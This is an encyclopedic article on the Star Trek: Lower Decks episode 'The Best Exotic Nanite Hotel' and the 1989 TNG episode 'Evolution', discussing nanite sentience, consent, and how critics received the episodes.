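# Star Trek: Lower Decks, "The Best Exotic Nanite Hotel" (2024), and its treatment of engineered sentient life

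## What happens in the episode, and what part do the nanites play?

*Star Trek: Lower Decks* is an American animated comedy for adults in the science-fiction franchise that began on television in 1966. It follows junior officers with menial jobs on the USS Cerritos, one of the least important ships in Starfleet, whereas most *Star Trek* series follow the captain and senior officers of a distinguished ship. Starfleet is the exploration and defence service of the Federation, the league of planets at the centre of *Star Trek*. Mike McMahan created the series, which ran for fifty episodes over five seasons on the streaming service Paramount+.

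"The Best Exotic Nanite Hotel" is the forty-third episode of *Lower Decks* and the third of its last season. Paramount+ released it on October 31, 2024, a week after the season's first two episodes. Stephanie Amante-Ritter wrote it and Brandon Williams directed it. The title puns on *The Best Exotic Marigold Hotel*, a 2011 film about retirees in India.

Most of the story, set in about 2382, follows five lieutenants. Beckett Mariner (voiced by Tawny Newsome) is sarcastic and will do almost anything to avoid an awkward conversation. Brad Boimler (Jack Quaid) is anxious and over-prepared. Sam Rutherford (Eugene Cordero) is an engineer. D'Vana Tendi (Noël Wells), from the green-skinned Orion species, has just rejoined the crew after some time among pirates. T'Lyn (Gabrielle Ruiz) is a Vulcan, from a species that prizes logic and keeps its feelings private.

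In *Star Trek*, a nanite is a microscopic robot that can copy itself and work with other nanites. Edwards (2024), in *'Star Trek: Lower Decks' Season 5 episode 3*, an explainer for Space.com, says they are ordinarily used in medicine and to repair computers and other machinery. Their ability to copy themselves causes trouble because a few nanites can grow into a very large swarm, though gamma radiation tends to harm them.

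### Sentience, autonomy and consent

Philosophers generally use "sentience" to mean the capacity for felt experience, so a mouse that can feel pain is sentient, however little it understands. *Star Trek* uses the word more loosely, usually for something closer to self-awareness and intelligence, so a sentient species is roughly one that a visiting crew could hold a conversation with. That standard excludes the mouse but might include a clever machine that feels nothing.

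Writers on this episode use "sentient" even more loosely. Edwards calls the swarm a "sentient blob", and BoLS's *Beckett Mariner, Bad Breakups, And 'Star Trek: Lower Decks'* (2024), a recap on a gaming news site, describes the crew chasing a "sentient nanite cluster". Neither gives a reason for using the word. It may have carried over from the 1989 episode "Evolution", in which a different colony of nanites won recognition as sentient.

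Autonomy means acting on one's own aims rather than under another's control. It differs from sentience, because a being that feels a great deal may still have no say in what it does. Consent is a being's free, informed agreement to what someone does to it. This requires more than felt experience, because the being must also understand what is proposed and be able to refuse it.

### The infestation

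The Cerritos arrives at the Cosmic Duchess, an interstellar cruise ship the size of a moon, with beaches, skiing, casinos and a jungle under separate domes. Captain Carol Freeman (Dawnn Lewis) explains the mission in her log, the spoken diary entry that opens many *Star Trek* episodes. Britt's *One Wild Star Trek AI Just Made a Surprising Comeback* quotes her as saying that a nanite cluster has "infested the resort, consuming metal to self-replicate", and that Starfleet has ordered the crew to "humanely capture and study" the robots. The order appears to rule out simply exterminating them, though Tendi jokingly calls the job "pest control" a few moments later.

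The nanites are not in charge of the ship, contrary to the Italian synopsis on *Star Trek: Lower Decks · Episode 5x3*, a database page built on the film and television catalogue TMDb. In that synopsis, the Cerritos helps a space resort managed by sentient nanites, and technical faults interrupt the crew's holiday. The English line on the same page, in which the heroes "hunt nanites on a resort", is correct, and the German and French versions agree with it. The Italian text also calls the heroes ensigns, a rank they no longer hold by this point in the series, so its writer was probably guessing from the title and an older description of the show.

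Mariner, Tendi, Rutherford and T'Lyn beam down to catch the cluster, which Rutherford nicknames "Glumpus". Jennifer Sh'reyan (Lauren Lapkus), Mariner's former girlfriend, takes Boimler's place on the team. According to *Star Trek Lower Decks (LOW) Season 5*, an episode guide on the fan site Ex Astris Scientia, the team finds and confines the cluster, but it grows and breaks out. The officers then lure it into a theatre, where they unwittingly feed it a large amount of energy.

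That second attempt makes the cluster swell into a giant icosahedron, the shape of a twenty-sided die, which rolls through the resort and consumes whatever it touches. Fangirlish (2024) compares the effect to *Katamari Damacy*, a video game in which the player rolls a ball that picks up everything in its path. According to Edwards, the icosahedron swallows Rutherford, Tendi and a visiting musician named Krog (Marcus Henderson), who performs as Krog on the Rocks and is T'Lyn's favourite artist. Mariner and Jennifer stay free, for part of the time in a golf cart without wheels. Mariner complains that an icosahedron, of all things, is about to kill them.

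### Who stops the cluster, and how

Krog plays the vibe tubes, a futuristic instrument that first appeared as a prop in the live-action series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994). The sound disrupts a signal from an unknown source that is controlling the nanites. Without the signal, the icosahedron falls apart.

T'Lyn is the one who plays, according to Ex Astris Scientia, Fangirlish and Redshirts Always Die's *"The Best Exotic Nanite Hotel" is a classic comedy of misunderstanding*. Telltale TV's *Star Trek: Lower Decks Season 5 Episode 3 Review* (2024) suggests that she should go on tour with Krog because of her performance.

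It is less clear who thinks of the method. Ex Astris Scientia credits Mariner and Jennifer, who work out the plan together after settling their quarrel. The BoLS recap likewise says that they break up amicably and then disrupt the cluster, and Edwards mentions a "well-timed intervention" by the pair before the vibe tubes come into play. Another summary says that Rutherford finds the way to disable the nanites. The first version is more likely, because Edwards places Rutherford among the people inside the icosahedron, where it would be hard to organise a concert, although he could have noticed the signal before it caught him. Rutherford does find out where the signal came from, and a short summary could easily have conflated that with finding the way to disable the nanites.

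Rutherford's return also shows that the icosahedron does not kill the people it swallows. Krog survives too, since Fangirlish describes T'Lyn sharing a moment with him after her victory.

Recaps describe what happens to the nanites differently. BoLS, the briefest of the three, uses the strongest wording, in which the team "destroy" the cluster. Redshirts Always Die describes the nanites as "incapacitated", and Ex Astris Scientia describes the structure breaking down. These accounts are compatible if the cluster breaks apart and its nanites merely stop working together, in which case the nanites may still be alive.

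### The ship behind the signal

Rutherford traces the signal to a microscopic starship, the USS Endeavour (some sources write "Endeavor"), a Starfleet vessel from a parallel universe where everything is far smaller. It belongs to the same class as the USS Voyager, the main ship in the earlier series *Star Trek: Voyager*. Its captain, Tersal, announces that the crew has been through "a month of hell", a joke about the two-part *Voyager* story "Year of Hell".

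The Endeavour's crew needed power and material to build a gate back to their own universe, and both must have been hard to get at their scale. Edwards explains that the crew pulled the nanites together to collect them, and that Glumpus was the result. So when the nanites ate metal, which Captain Freeman's log describes as a means of self-replication, they were also gathering supplies for the crew. It is unclear from Edwards's wording whether the crew made the nanites or gathered ones already loose on the cruise ship. Either way, the crew controlled the cluster, which bears on whether it was ever acting for itself.

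The tiny ship connects the episode to the season-long story. Rifts between universes have been opening, and in the first episode one pulls in the Cerritos, whose crew meet slightly different versions of themselves. Fangirlish attributes the Endeavour's arrival to the same rifts. The ninth episode explains them as a side effect of another vessel's travel between universes, so the Endeavour's crew did not cause the accident that stranded them.

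### Mariner and Jennifer, Boimler and the admiral

The nanite hunt shares the episode with two stories about people who fail to talk to each other. Mariner and Jennifer's romance seemed to be over by the end of the third season, but neither had ever said so. According to Gizmodo's *Star Trek: Lower Decks Is Growing the Beard in More Ways Than One*, Mariner had decided that they were finished and assumed that acting distant would make that clear. Now Jennifer turns up for the mission, kisses her, and behaves as though nothing has changed, and T'Lyn wonders whether Jennifer has a brain parasite.

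Mariner's friends tell her to talk to Jennifer about their relationship. "Assumptions are anathema to communication," T'Lyn says. But Mariner learns that this is Jennifer's last day before she transfers to the USS Manitoba, and decides to play along until she leaves. Once the icosahedron is loose, Jennifer admits she knew they were no longer together. She had been pretending in order to make Mariner talk after a year of avoidance. They apologise and formally break up, then turn their attention to the cluster.

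Boimler, meanwhile, joins Commander Jack Ransom (Jerry O'Connell) and chief engineer Andy Billups (Paul Scheer) to search for Admiral Milius (Toby Huss), who has deserted his post and is hiding on the Cosmic Duchess. Before they leave, crewman Jet Manhaver, who has just lost both hands on a mission with Ransom, warns Boimler that Ransom uses junior officers as human shields. The warning seems right when Boimler goes over a cliff into a river and other guests attack him, one of them because he eats in front of people who regard eating as private.

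The trail ends at a jungle compound where Milius lives among devoted followers. He is a parody of Colonel Kurtz, the renegade in the 1979 film *Apocalypse Now*, which John Milius co-wrote. The followers capture all three officers. The admiral tells Boimler that he left because Starfleet kept giving him dull assignments, such as milking space whales, and assumes that Boimler feels just as mistreated. Boimler appears to side with him, then frees Ransom and Billups and helps subdue him. Ransom had never thought to tell Boimler why he picked him. He chose him because he considers him a well-prepared and responsible officer and, as Ex Astris Scientia notes, because Boimler is wiry enough to crawl through ducts.

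The two missions meet at the end. Milius wanted more interesting work than space whales, and the Endeavour's crew still has no way back to its own universe, so he returns to duty and takes on the job of getting them home.

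## What had Star Trek already decided about nanites?

The nanites that won recognition appear in "Evolution", which opened the third season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* on September 25, 1989. Michael Piller wrote the teleplay from a story he devised with Michael Wagner, and Winrich Kolbe directed. The series follows the starship Enterprise under Captain Jean-Luc Picard (Patrick Stewart). The episode takes place about sixteen years before the cruise-ship mission in *Lower Decks*.

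According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, an early plot used dust mites instead of nanites. The mites gained sentience and flew around the Enterprise in miniature aircraft. David Krieger, the scientific consultant, says he laughed out loud when he read it. His objections led the writers to replace the mites with something more plausible.

### A school project gets loose

Wesley Crusher (Wil Wheaton) is a seventeen-year-old acting ensign who helps fly the ship and spends most of his spare time studying for Starfleet Academy. For a genetics project, he takes some nanites, robots that doctors send into living cells, from the sickbay's supplies. Each nanite normally works alone. Wesley correctly theorizes that nanites working together could combine their skills and become more useful, so he lets two of them interact. While collecting data through the night, he falls asleep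 with the container open, and the pair escape.

The Enterprise is carrying Dr. Paul Stubbs (Ken Jenkins), an astrophysicist who has spent twenty years on a probe he calls "the egg". He wants to study a stellar explosion that occurs every 196 years, and the next is eighteen hours away. As the crew prepares to launch the probe, the ship lurches towards a stream of matter from the star and the shields fail. Later, a food dispenser floods a glass with water, the sensors show an attacking ship that does not exist, and a Sousa march plays on every channel.

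The computer's own checks show no faults, but when the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, examines the circuits, he finds them disintegrating, as if someone had climbed inside and started taking them apart. The nanites are breaking down parts of the computer to make more nanites, and one system after another fails.

The *Next Generation* episode "Evolution" is vague about how cooperation between two medical robots leads to reproduction and then to thought. Keith DeCandido, who writes *Star Trek* novels, calls it a "heckuva leap" in his Reactor review, *Evolution*. A Seton Hill University blog post, *Evolution (ST:TNG Rewatch, Season Three, Episode 1)*, points out that the nanites acquire language, aesthetics and ethics within hours.

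Wesley suspects the truth before anyone else. He sets traps in the ship's lounge and confides in Guinan (Whoopi Goldberg), who runs the bar. When he tells her that he always gets an A, she mutters, "So did Doctor Frankenstein." One trap catches a nanite, and he confesses to his mother, Dr. Beverly Crusher (Gates McFadden), the chief medical officer.

### The argument over killing them

The senior officers meet to decide what to do. Wesley shows them how nanites absorb a memory crystal and replicate. Dr. Crusher argues that the nanites have become a new collective intelligence, because they operate together and teach each other skills.

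Stubbs thinks this is nonsense. He has seen nanites being built at a plant in Dakar, Senegal, and insists that there can be no "civilization of computer chips". This is a poor argument, because where a thing was built is little evidence of what it can do now. The ship's second officer, Data (Brent Spiner), who is in the same meeting, is an android and was also built.

Stubbs makes a better argument when he compares the nanites to viruses. Dr. Crusher asks him how he explains what he has just watched, and he replies that it is no stranger than watching a virus reproduce, and that a virus is at least a lifeform. He then asks how many viruses she has destroyed in her career. This is a fair answer to the demonstration with the crystal, since self-replication doesn't prove thought. But it doesn't address her other evidence, that the nanites teach each other skills, which viruses don't do.

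The nanites' motives do not interest him either. He asks why a mosquito bites and who cares, and recommends that they "call an exterminator", according to the *Episode Quotes* page on TrekCore, a *Star Trek* news site.

Without settling who is right, Picard says he cannot exterminate something that may or may not be intelligent, and reminds Stubbs that there is still time. On this view, the possibility of intelligence is enough to rule out killing the nanites, which makes sense because nobody could undo the killing if Dr. Crusher proved right. But Picard says this when waiting is still fairly safe, and he does not say how much risk he would accept to spare the nanites. He orders Data and Wesley to look for another solution, and they try weak bursts of gamma radiation to slow the nanites down.

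Worf (Michael Dorn), the security chief, joins the dispute later, after the nanites have endangered the crew, and suggests that extermination may be the only option left. Stubbs wants the same thing, but Reactor's reviewer finds the position more sympathetic coming from Worf because he is worried about everyone aboard rather than an experiment. Worf's argument could still hold if Dr. Crusher is right, because people may sometimes kill an intelligent attacker in self-defence. But it depends on the premise that nothing else will work, and at that point nobody has tried talking to the nanites.

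Theme Ontology's *Evolution story*, an entry in a database of themes in fiction, lists the quarrel under "AI rights", with Stubbs denying that the nanites have any. That label fits Stubbs's position well enough, but it fits Picard's less well, since he refuses to kill the nanites before he knows whether they could have rights.

### Does retaliation show a mind?

Stubbs ends the search for a gentler method. He climbs down to the computer core and asks whether anyone has tried a strong charge of gamma radiation. Data warns him that it would kill the nanites. Stubbs says, "I know," and fires, killing all the nanites in the upper core. Soon afterwards, toxic nitrogen oxide floods the bridge, and Commander William Riker, the first officer, has to clear it manually.

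Data takes this as proof that Stubbs is wrong about the nanites. He says they acted against life support in direct response to the shooting, which is difficult to see as anything but retaliation. He concludes that they have a collective intelligence.

The inference is weaker than he makes it sound. The nanites had been disabling one system after another for hours, so the air supply might just have been next. Stubbs had also just fired radiation into the computer that helps run the ship, which could have caused a fault on its own. Even if the nanites were hitting back, that need not take much thought or make them a civilisation, since wasps also sting people who disturb their nest.

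Better evidence comes later, when Stubbs is under guard in his quarters and a bolt of electricity from the food replicator strikes him. If the nanites did this deliberately, they had worked out which of about a thousand people aboard had shot at them, located him and used the ship's equipment as a weapon, which wasps cannot do. Picard says he cannot believe the attack was arbitrary.

An editing cut supports this reading. In an early version of the episode, which a collector put online in 2013, a faulty replicator electrocutes a nurse before Stubbs has fired at anything. Had that scene stayed in, the shock to Stubbs could have looked like the same fault happening again. TrekCore's *Five more deleted scenes from TNG S3's “Evolution”!* notes that without the scene, the attack on Stubbs is the only direct assault on anyone aboard.

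The nanites' intelligence is hard to doubt once they begin to talk, ask questions and negotiate. So Data was right, though on thin evidence.

The nanites' retaliation does not show that they feel anything, since a system might identify an attacker and strike back to protect itself without feeling pain. Their conversation does not settle the question either. Speaking through Data, they call humans "very... strange looking creatures", which could express surprise or distaste, or just report that humans look unlike anything they have met.

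The writers at one point suggested that the nanites have feelings. In another deleted scene, Counselor Deanna Troi (Marina Sirtis), who can sense other people's emotions, detects "emotional growth" in them. TrekCore is glad the scene was cut, arguing that Troi cannot sense Data or his twin, Lore, so she should not be able to sense simpler machines. But Lore does have emotions in *Star Trek*. If Troi cannot detect his, her failure to detect any in the nanites would not show that they feel nothing. The broadcast version leaves open whether they feel anything, so Ex Astris Scientia's *The Next Generation (TNG) Season 3* goes beyond the evidence in saying that they "developed a consciousness", if consciousness means felt experience.

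### From an extermination order to a settlement

After the gas attack, Picard confines Stubbs to his quarters and asks Data whether they can communicate with the nanites. Data starts modifying the universal translator, the device that lets *Star Trek* crews understand alien languages. He has not yet succeeded when the nanites attack Stubbs, who begs Picard from sickbay to kill them.

Picard agrees, returns to the bridge and tells Riker that he has decided to irradiate the nanites. He had earlier refused to kill something that might be intelligent, but he abandons that principle immediately after the attack, which is the best evidence so far that the nanites are intelligent. He does so because the attack also showed how dangerous they could be. Worf is preparing the gamma generators when Data announces that he has made contact through the translator, shortly before the nanites would have been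 destroyed.

The official StarTrek.com synopsis, reprinted in TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, adds that the nanites distrust humans and refuse a cease-fire. It probably follows an earlier script, because the editors removed references to a cease-fire from the finished episode. The nanites' later agreement would carry more weight as consent if the episode had shown them refusing first.

Data then proposes that the nanites enter his body and speak through him. Worf objects that this would give them control of a Starfleet commander. Data admits that the risk is enormous but thinks the gesture would show trust, and Picard allows it. Data's own consent is hard to fault, since the plan is his and he knows better than anyone how he works and what might go wrong.

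The nanites' consent to this step also looks sound. Data sends them the proposal with a diagram of the route they would take through his neural network, so they know what he is asking, and they accept even though they could stay where they are.

The nanites' agreement to the peace is less well informed. Once inside Data, they ask why they were attacked. In Memory Alpha's summary, Picard tells them that "they misinterpreted their actions as an attack", which could mean either that the crew mistook the nanites' feeding for an attack or that the nanites mistook the crew's behaviour for one. The first reading is more likely. The nanites respond that they were only looking for raw materials to replicate and meant no harm, which is a natural reply to an admission that the crew had misjudged them. The second reading would also make Picard's answer false, since Stubbs did attack them.

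Even as an admission, it is incomplete. Stubbs fired because the nanites were in the way of his experiment, not because he had misread their intentions. To his credit, he tells them he was protecting his life's work, apologises for the deaths, and puts himself at their mercy. But nobody in the summary tells the nanites about the second plan, which Picard himself ordered. They make peace believing that one frightened scientist wanted them dead, unaware that the captain negotiating with them had been moments from killing them all.

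Picard suggests ending the conflict because "mistakes were made on both sides". The nanites accept and ask to leave the ship, which they find too confining. This counts in favour of the settlement, since leaving was their idea. If they had known about Picard's order, they might only have been keener to go, or they might have asked for guarantees or held on to the computer until they had somewhere safe to live.

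Stubbs uses his influence to have the planet Kavis Alpha IV designated as the nanites' home. They leave Data unharmed and help rebuild the computer core in time for the experiment. It is unclear whether they chose the planet or knew anything about it. Its name suggests that it lies in the same region as a star that explodes every 196 years.

So *Star Trek* recognised these nanites by reaching an agreement with them. They receive an apology and a planet, and a captain's log refers to "the nanite civilization", but there is no hearing or ruling on what they are. Great Books Guy (2026), a review blog, compares them to the Horta, a creature from the 1967 episode "The Devil in the Dark" that lives in rock and kills miners. In that episode, too, the humans mean to kill the creature until a crew member finds a way to communicate with it, and they learn that it has been protecting its eggs.

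### What critics found missing

Piller was proud of some of the character scenes in "Evolution" but considered it a "B-episode". He admitted that neither he nor Wagner had an ending for it. DeCandido criticizes the ending in his Reactor review, which gives the episode five out of ten. He complains that Wesley creates an entire species and the script has it "fobbed off in a log entry". Wesley also nearly destroys the ship and faces no consequences.

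The complaint is fair, but the story may not need a punishment. Wesley does own up, and leaving a container open is a minor offence for a tired seventeen-year-old. It is stranger that he never meets the nanites he created. According to Memory Alpha, Picard, Riker, Worf, Data and Stubbs are in the computer core for the negotiation, but Wesley is not. Guinan's joke about Frankenstein, which DeCandido calls unsubtle, fits better than she could have known, because Frankenstein's great failing in Mary Shelley's novel is that he abandons his creature.

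Kolbe liked the idea of a scientist who discovers consequences he had not considered. But he felt that everyone, including the writers, treated a Wesley story as a children's show and so did not give "a very serious issue" proper treatment. James Hunt, reviewing the episode for Den of Geek in 2014, enjoyed the scenes between Stubbs and Wesley but thought the episode would have been stronger with more attention to its characters and philosophical moments. Picard's order to irradiate the nanites would have been a good place for that, because the officers hardly debate it, though they had debated killing the nanites at length when Stubbs suggested it.

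## Does the episode treat the nanites as beings with minds and wishes?

Two remarks at the start of the mission seem to conflict. Captain Freeman's orders are to capture the nanites "humanely", a word people use for creatures that can suffer, not for machines. Tendi then calls the job pest control, which classes the nanites with rats.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because people already practice humane pest control. Someone who buys a live mousetrap believes that a mouse can suffer, but still wants it out of the kitchen and sees no need to negotiate with it. If Freeman's orders work the same way, they imply that the nanites may be sentient in the philosophers' sense of being able to feel, but not in the usual *Star Trek* sense of being someone the crew could talk to.

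They may not imply even that. In "Evolution", Picard came close to exterminating a nanite colony that could talk, so Starfleet has good reason to be careful with any loose nanites. A rule to take them alive would make sense even if nearly every cluster proved mindless. Or the word may be a joke about an organisation so considerate that it worries about the comfort of robots.

Neither the episode's writer, Stephanie Amante-Ritter, nor the showrunner, Mike McMahan, appears to have said publicly what the nanites are meant to be. McMahan's reported comments on the season are about other things, such as bringing in characters from *Star Trek: Enterprise*.

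### Are these the nanites of 1989?

Britt, writing for Inverse, thinks these are probably the nanites from "Evolution". On his account, they left their planet, Kavis Alpha IV, and spread in search of metal. Sixteen years is plenty of time for that. He also points out that the basic situation is identical. If he is right, the cluster belongs to a people with whom the Enterprise made peace, and there is little doubt that they are intelligent.

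The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because any loose nanites in *Star Trek* might eat machinery and multiply. The episode's nanites could also have come from many other places. Edwards notes in the Space.com explainer that doctors use nanites in both *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* and *Star Trek: Voyager*, and a cruise ship the size of a moon presumably has its own sickbays and many computers to maintain. Edwards treats the cluster as a "sub-species" that "follows a different program" from its predecessors.

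The colony's history also counts against Britt's view. If the nanites eating an occupied resort were descended from nanites that could negotiate, Starfleet would have reason to remind them of the settlement before setting traps. Britt observes that Starfleet seems to know what to do about an infestation. Such a routine suits a familiar technical problem better than a dispute with a recognised species.

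His article does not discuss the USS Endeavour, perhaps to avoid giving away the ending. This is the largest gap in his case, because the tiny ship explains why the nanites came together and what the metal was for. Both stories could be true if the Endeavour's crew came across migrants from Kavis Alpha IV and took control of them. But nobody confirms that migration, and the plot works without it, since the crew could have hijacked any nanites.

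### Ordinary machines, or captives?

The nanites may simply be machines that do what the signal makes them do, and their role in the plot doesn't require them to have an inner life. Rigel Ailur, in *Star Trek Review* for the website Sci-Fi Bulletin, calls them "basically a McGuffin", meaning something that sets a plot going but whose nature hardly matters. They are there so that Mariner and Jennifer can have their talk. Telltale TV describes them similarly, as the pressure that finally pushes Mariner into an official break-up.

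The franchise's history also supports this view, because it shows that nanites do not automatically have minds. According to Alien Species, a fan-written wiki, people in *Star Trek* regarded nanites as non-intelligent until 2366, the year of Wesley's experiment.

Starfleet seems to have kept thinking of nanites as tools. In the two-part story "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Enterprise crew consider using nanites against the Borg, a hostile collective of part-machine beings. Edwards says they drop the idea because modifying the nanites would take weeks they don't have. He mentions no objection on the nanites' behalf, although the same crew had recently made peace with a nanite civilisation. Either the officers were being callous in an emergency, or the recognition of 1989 covered only that colony, not nanites in general. The second explanation is more charitable and also fits the medical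 uses.

Nothing the cluster does on the Cosmic Duchess requires a mind. It eats, grows, breaks out of confinement and rolls over whatever is in its way. In the 1989 episode, the nanites targeted Dr. Stubbs, the one man who had shot at them, but recaps of the 2024 episode don't describe the cluster singling anyone out. The icosahedron also collapses when the vibe tubes block the signal, whereas a collective intelligence might have held itself together or fled. This is only suggestive, because suddenly losing a controlling signal could also stun a mind.

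The remaining possibility is that the nanites are sentient and the signal overrides them. This would explain the humane orders and the cluster's silence, and it would reconcile Edwards's word "sentient" with his account of the Endeavour's crew creating the cluster. But the cluster's behaviour can't support this view, because anything the nanites do while the signal lasts may be the crew's doing, and no recap records them doing anything after it stops. The only other evidence is one adverb in a captain's log and reviewers' habit of calling the swarm sentient. That is too little to favour this view over the idea that the nanites are ordinary machines, but the view can't be ruled out either.

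### Whose aims does the cluster serve?

For most of the episode, the cluster seems to be acting for itself. It is hungry, it gets loose, and the officers chase it like an animal. Then Rutherford finds the Endeavour, a tiny ship, and the hunger turns out to be its crew's. Fangirlish blames the ship for the trouble rather than the nanites. That seems right, since beings with no control over their actions are not to blame for them, whether or not they can feel.

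It is harder to decide how much to blame the Endeavour's crew. They were stranded through no fault of their own in a universe where, as Edwards points out, an amoeba could crush them. To people that small, a moon-sized cruise ship might not look like a ship. But they are Starfleet officers, presumably with working sensors, and the place they were taking apart was full of guests. It is also unclear how closely they controlled the nanites. If their signal guided the icosahedron from moment to moment, they rolled it over Rutherford and Tendi themselves. If it only set the nanites gathering supplies, they are still to blame, but less so, for starting something dangerous and failing to stop it.

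If the nanites are sentient, the crew have wronged not only the guests but also the nanites, which they commandeered and put to work. *Star Trek* usually treats taking over someone else's body as a serious wrong. In the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery*, an artificial intelligence called Control uses nanites to possess an intelligence officer named Leland. The Borg inject people with nanoprobes, microscopic machines that take over their cells and help turn them into drones. Control and the Borg are among the franchise's worst villains. On the Cosmic Duchess, likeable castaways have taken over the nanites.

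In the recaps, no one on screen objects to the Endeavour's use of the nanites or asks whether the nanites minded. Helping the Endeavour home is a kind and sensible ending if the nanites are equipment, but if they have minds and wishes, the Cerritos crew have helped a ship that used forced labour.

### Did anyone ask the nanites?

Both crews begin by setting traps. A still in Britt's article shows Jennifer setting one up at the resort, much as Wesley did in the Enterprise's lounge. Because both crews used them, the traps are little evidence of how either crew regarded the nanites.

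After that, the Enterprise's officers look for intelligence, make contact and settle terms, whereas the team on the Cosmic Duchess traps the cluster and then breaks it up. The Ex Astris Scientia synopsis, the most detailed of the recaps, mentions no attempt to speak to the cluster, and neither do the shorter ones. The recaps could have left out a passing joke about it, but a real exchange with the nanites would have changed the story too much for all of them to omit.

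Comparing only the steps each crew took makes the 1989 crew look better than it was, however. They made contact only after Stubbs had attacked the nanites with gamma radiation and Picard was about to destroy the rest. The *Lower Decks* team never resorts to radiation. Playing the vibe tubes is a mild way to stop the nanites, and it also freed them if they were captives. It is unreasonable to expect much diplomacy from people with a giant die bearing down on them and two friends inside it. But the team had confined the cluster earlier, in a calmer moment, and nobody seems to have tried to communicate with it then.

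Saying hello might have worked even if the nanites are mindless. The Endeavour's crew were sending signals and perhaps listening for them too, and they are willing to talk once Rutherford finds them. A message meant for the cluster might have reached the crew and saved trouble. It would not have obtained the nanites' consent, because the answer would have come from the people controlling them. Finding out what the nanites themselves thought would have required blocking the crew's signal before asking.

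The orders to "capture and study" the nanites leave little room for that question, because they settle in advance that the nanites will be studied, whatever they would prefer. Biologists routinely do this to beetles, but doing it to the colony on Kavis Alpha IV would be kidnapping. Starfleet could have used the study to check for intelligence, much as in the 1989 investigation, but it is unclear whether any study takes place. The recaps pay little attention to the nanites after the icosahedron falls apart, and none reports whether the Cerritos collects the robots, the resort sweeps them up or the Endeavour keeps them to finish its gate. *Lower Decks: The Best Exotic Nanite Hotel* (2024), a post on the Dr. Heimlich blog, describes the team's task as finding a way to "eradicate" the nanites, which contradicts the more humane orders in Freeman's log.

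T'Lyn's remark about assumptions is about Jennifer, though it would also be good advice about the nanites. Redshirts Always Die finds the theme of assumption and miscommunication in the two human plots, and says the nanite problem "took a backseat" to them. The notes to It's Got Star Trek's *#263* (2024), a podcast episode, likewise say that Mariner and Boimler learn about "the darker side of casual assumptions".

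They are right about the script's emphasis. In both human plots, a colleague's explanation clears up a false belief. The nanite story starts similarly, with the team mistaking the cluster for an infestation and then discovering people behind it. But Rutherford corrects that mistake by tracing a signal, not by talking to anyone, and the recaps contain no mention of anyone being embarrassed by it. Viewers can apply T'Lyn's advice to the nanites, which makes the episode more interesting, but there is little sign that the writer intended this.

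### Other nanites and other minds in the series

Nanites had escaped once before in *Lower Decks*. In the second-season episode "The Spy Humongous", Boimler knocks over a jar of nanobots, and some get out because Billups hadn't screwed the lid on properly. The accident is much like the one that begins "Evolution". Edwards recalls that Tendi is delighted to meet "these tiny terrors", while Mariner complains that they are eating her fingerprints. The nanobots' feelings don't come up, and the incident is over quickly.

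The series is far more attentive to engineered beings that can speak. Peanut Hamper, who joins the Cerritos as an ensign, is an exocomp, a small flying repair robot of a type that Data defended as living beings in the 1992 *Next Generation* episode "The Quality of Life". In the first-season finale, the crew need her to carry a computer virus onto an enemy ship, but she refuses and beams herself away. Her refusal is selfish, and the joke depends on everyone accepting that she is a person who can let her friends down, which nobody would accept about the cluster.

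AGIMUS, a malevolent computer voiced by Jeffrey Combs, appears in "Where Pleasant Fountains Lie". *Huzzah* (2021), a Tor.com review of the episode, places AGIMUS in a long line of *Star Trek* computers that control whole worlds. AGIMUS is an engineered mind with many wishes, most of them about conquest, and Mariner and Boimler have to keep it from talking its way into control of a ship because they understand very well what it wants.

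"Fully Dilated", which aired four weeks after the nanite episode, is a closer comparison because it also involves something stranded from a parallel universe. Tendi finds the severed head of another universe's Data and reactivates it in secret. She treats it partly as a science project, but she also talks to it at length. Nobody doubts that its opinions are worth hearing, and Captain Freeman later listens to its recommendation about who should become senior science officer. The crew send it home through the rift.

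The series also has its characters listen to two natural beings that first appear as threats. *Buncha rocks always beats centuries of technological progress* (2023), another Tor.com review, recounts how a threatening moss in the 2023 episode "Caves" turns out to speak and to want a story. In "Starbase 80?!", two weeks after the nanite episode, people on the Cerritos begin to growl and lick the walls because Clem, an energy being trying to communicate, has accidentally possessed them. Ex Astris Scientia describes how a doctor ends the crisis by using a dip net to knock out the dolphin that Clem is inhabiting. They all talk only after that, and Clem promises to harm no one and settles on the starbase.

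The crew of the Cerritos often stop a threat first and find out what it wanted later. They also act first on the Cosmic Duchess, but afterwards they talk to the Endeavour, not the cluster. Given that pattern, the cluster's silence suggests that the writers did not think of it as a character. It is weak evidence about whether the nanites have minds, because the nanites in the 1989 episode were also silent until Data altered the translator.

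## How was the episode received?

Reviewers mostly enjoyed the episode, but few thought it was among the series' best. The Dr. Heimlich blog gave it the highest rating, an A-. Ailur gave it seven out of ten in Sci-Fi Bulletin. Jammer's Reviews gave it two stars, below the site's average of two and a half for the season. No episode that season got more than three stars there, and only "Shades of Green", released a week earlier, got fewer than two. Ex Astris Scientia rated it 4, after giving the previous two episodes 7 and 5.

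Reviewers' scores for the episode differed more than their opinions of it. Ailur calls it solid and fun, with "nothing particularly good or bad to make it stand out". Ex Astris Scientia considers it "nothing special" but not a bad episode. The hosts of It's Got Star Trek thought its character plots "well-executed (if somewhat standard)". Ex Astris Scientia seems to have marked the episode down for its timing, because the reviewer did not want old problems to come back so near the end of the series.

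### Was the old romance worth reopening?

Mariner and Jennifer's relationship had bothered reviewers for two years. *The Good, the Bad, and the Interesting* (2022), a Tor.com overview of the third season, complained that the relationship never developed. The couple went from anxiety to happily tormenting Jennifer's pretentious friends, and then Jennifer sided with the rest of the crew against Mariner. The season finale left the quarrel unresolved. The reviewer nearly listed this among the season's faults but decided to wait for the fourth season.

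The series then largely dropped Jennifer, which Gizmodo's reviewer counts among its biggest disappointments. *Star Trek* has rarely put a queer relationship at the centre of a series, and Mariner came across as callous because she never seemed to spend time with her girlfriend. The reviewer therefore likes the 2024 episode's explanation that Mariner dropped Jennifer at about the same time as the show did, and takes it as an admission of a mistake that can no longer be undone.

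It is also a convenient excuse, since it blames Mariner for an absence that the writers caused, and it ignores Jennifer's part in the quarrel. Tor.com had asked how Jennifer's willingness to believe the worst of Mariner would affect the relationship, but the 2024 reviews don't mention it. They treat the silence as Mariner's fault, although she had some reason to think the relationship was over.

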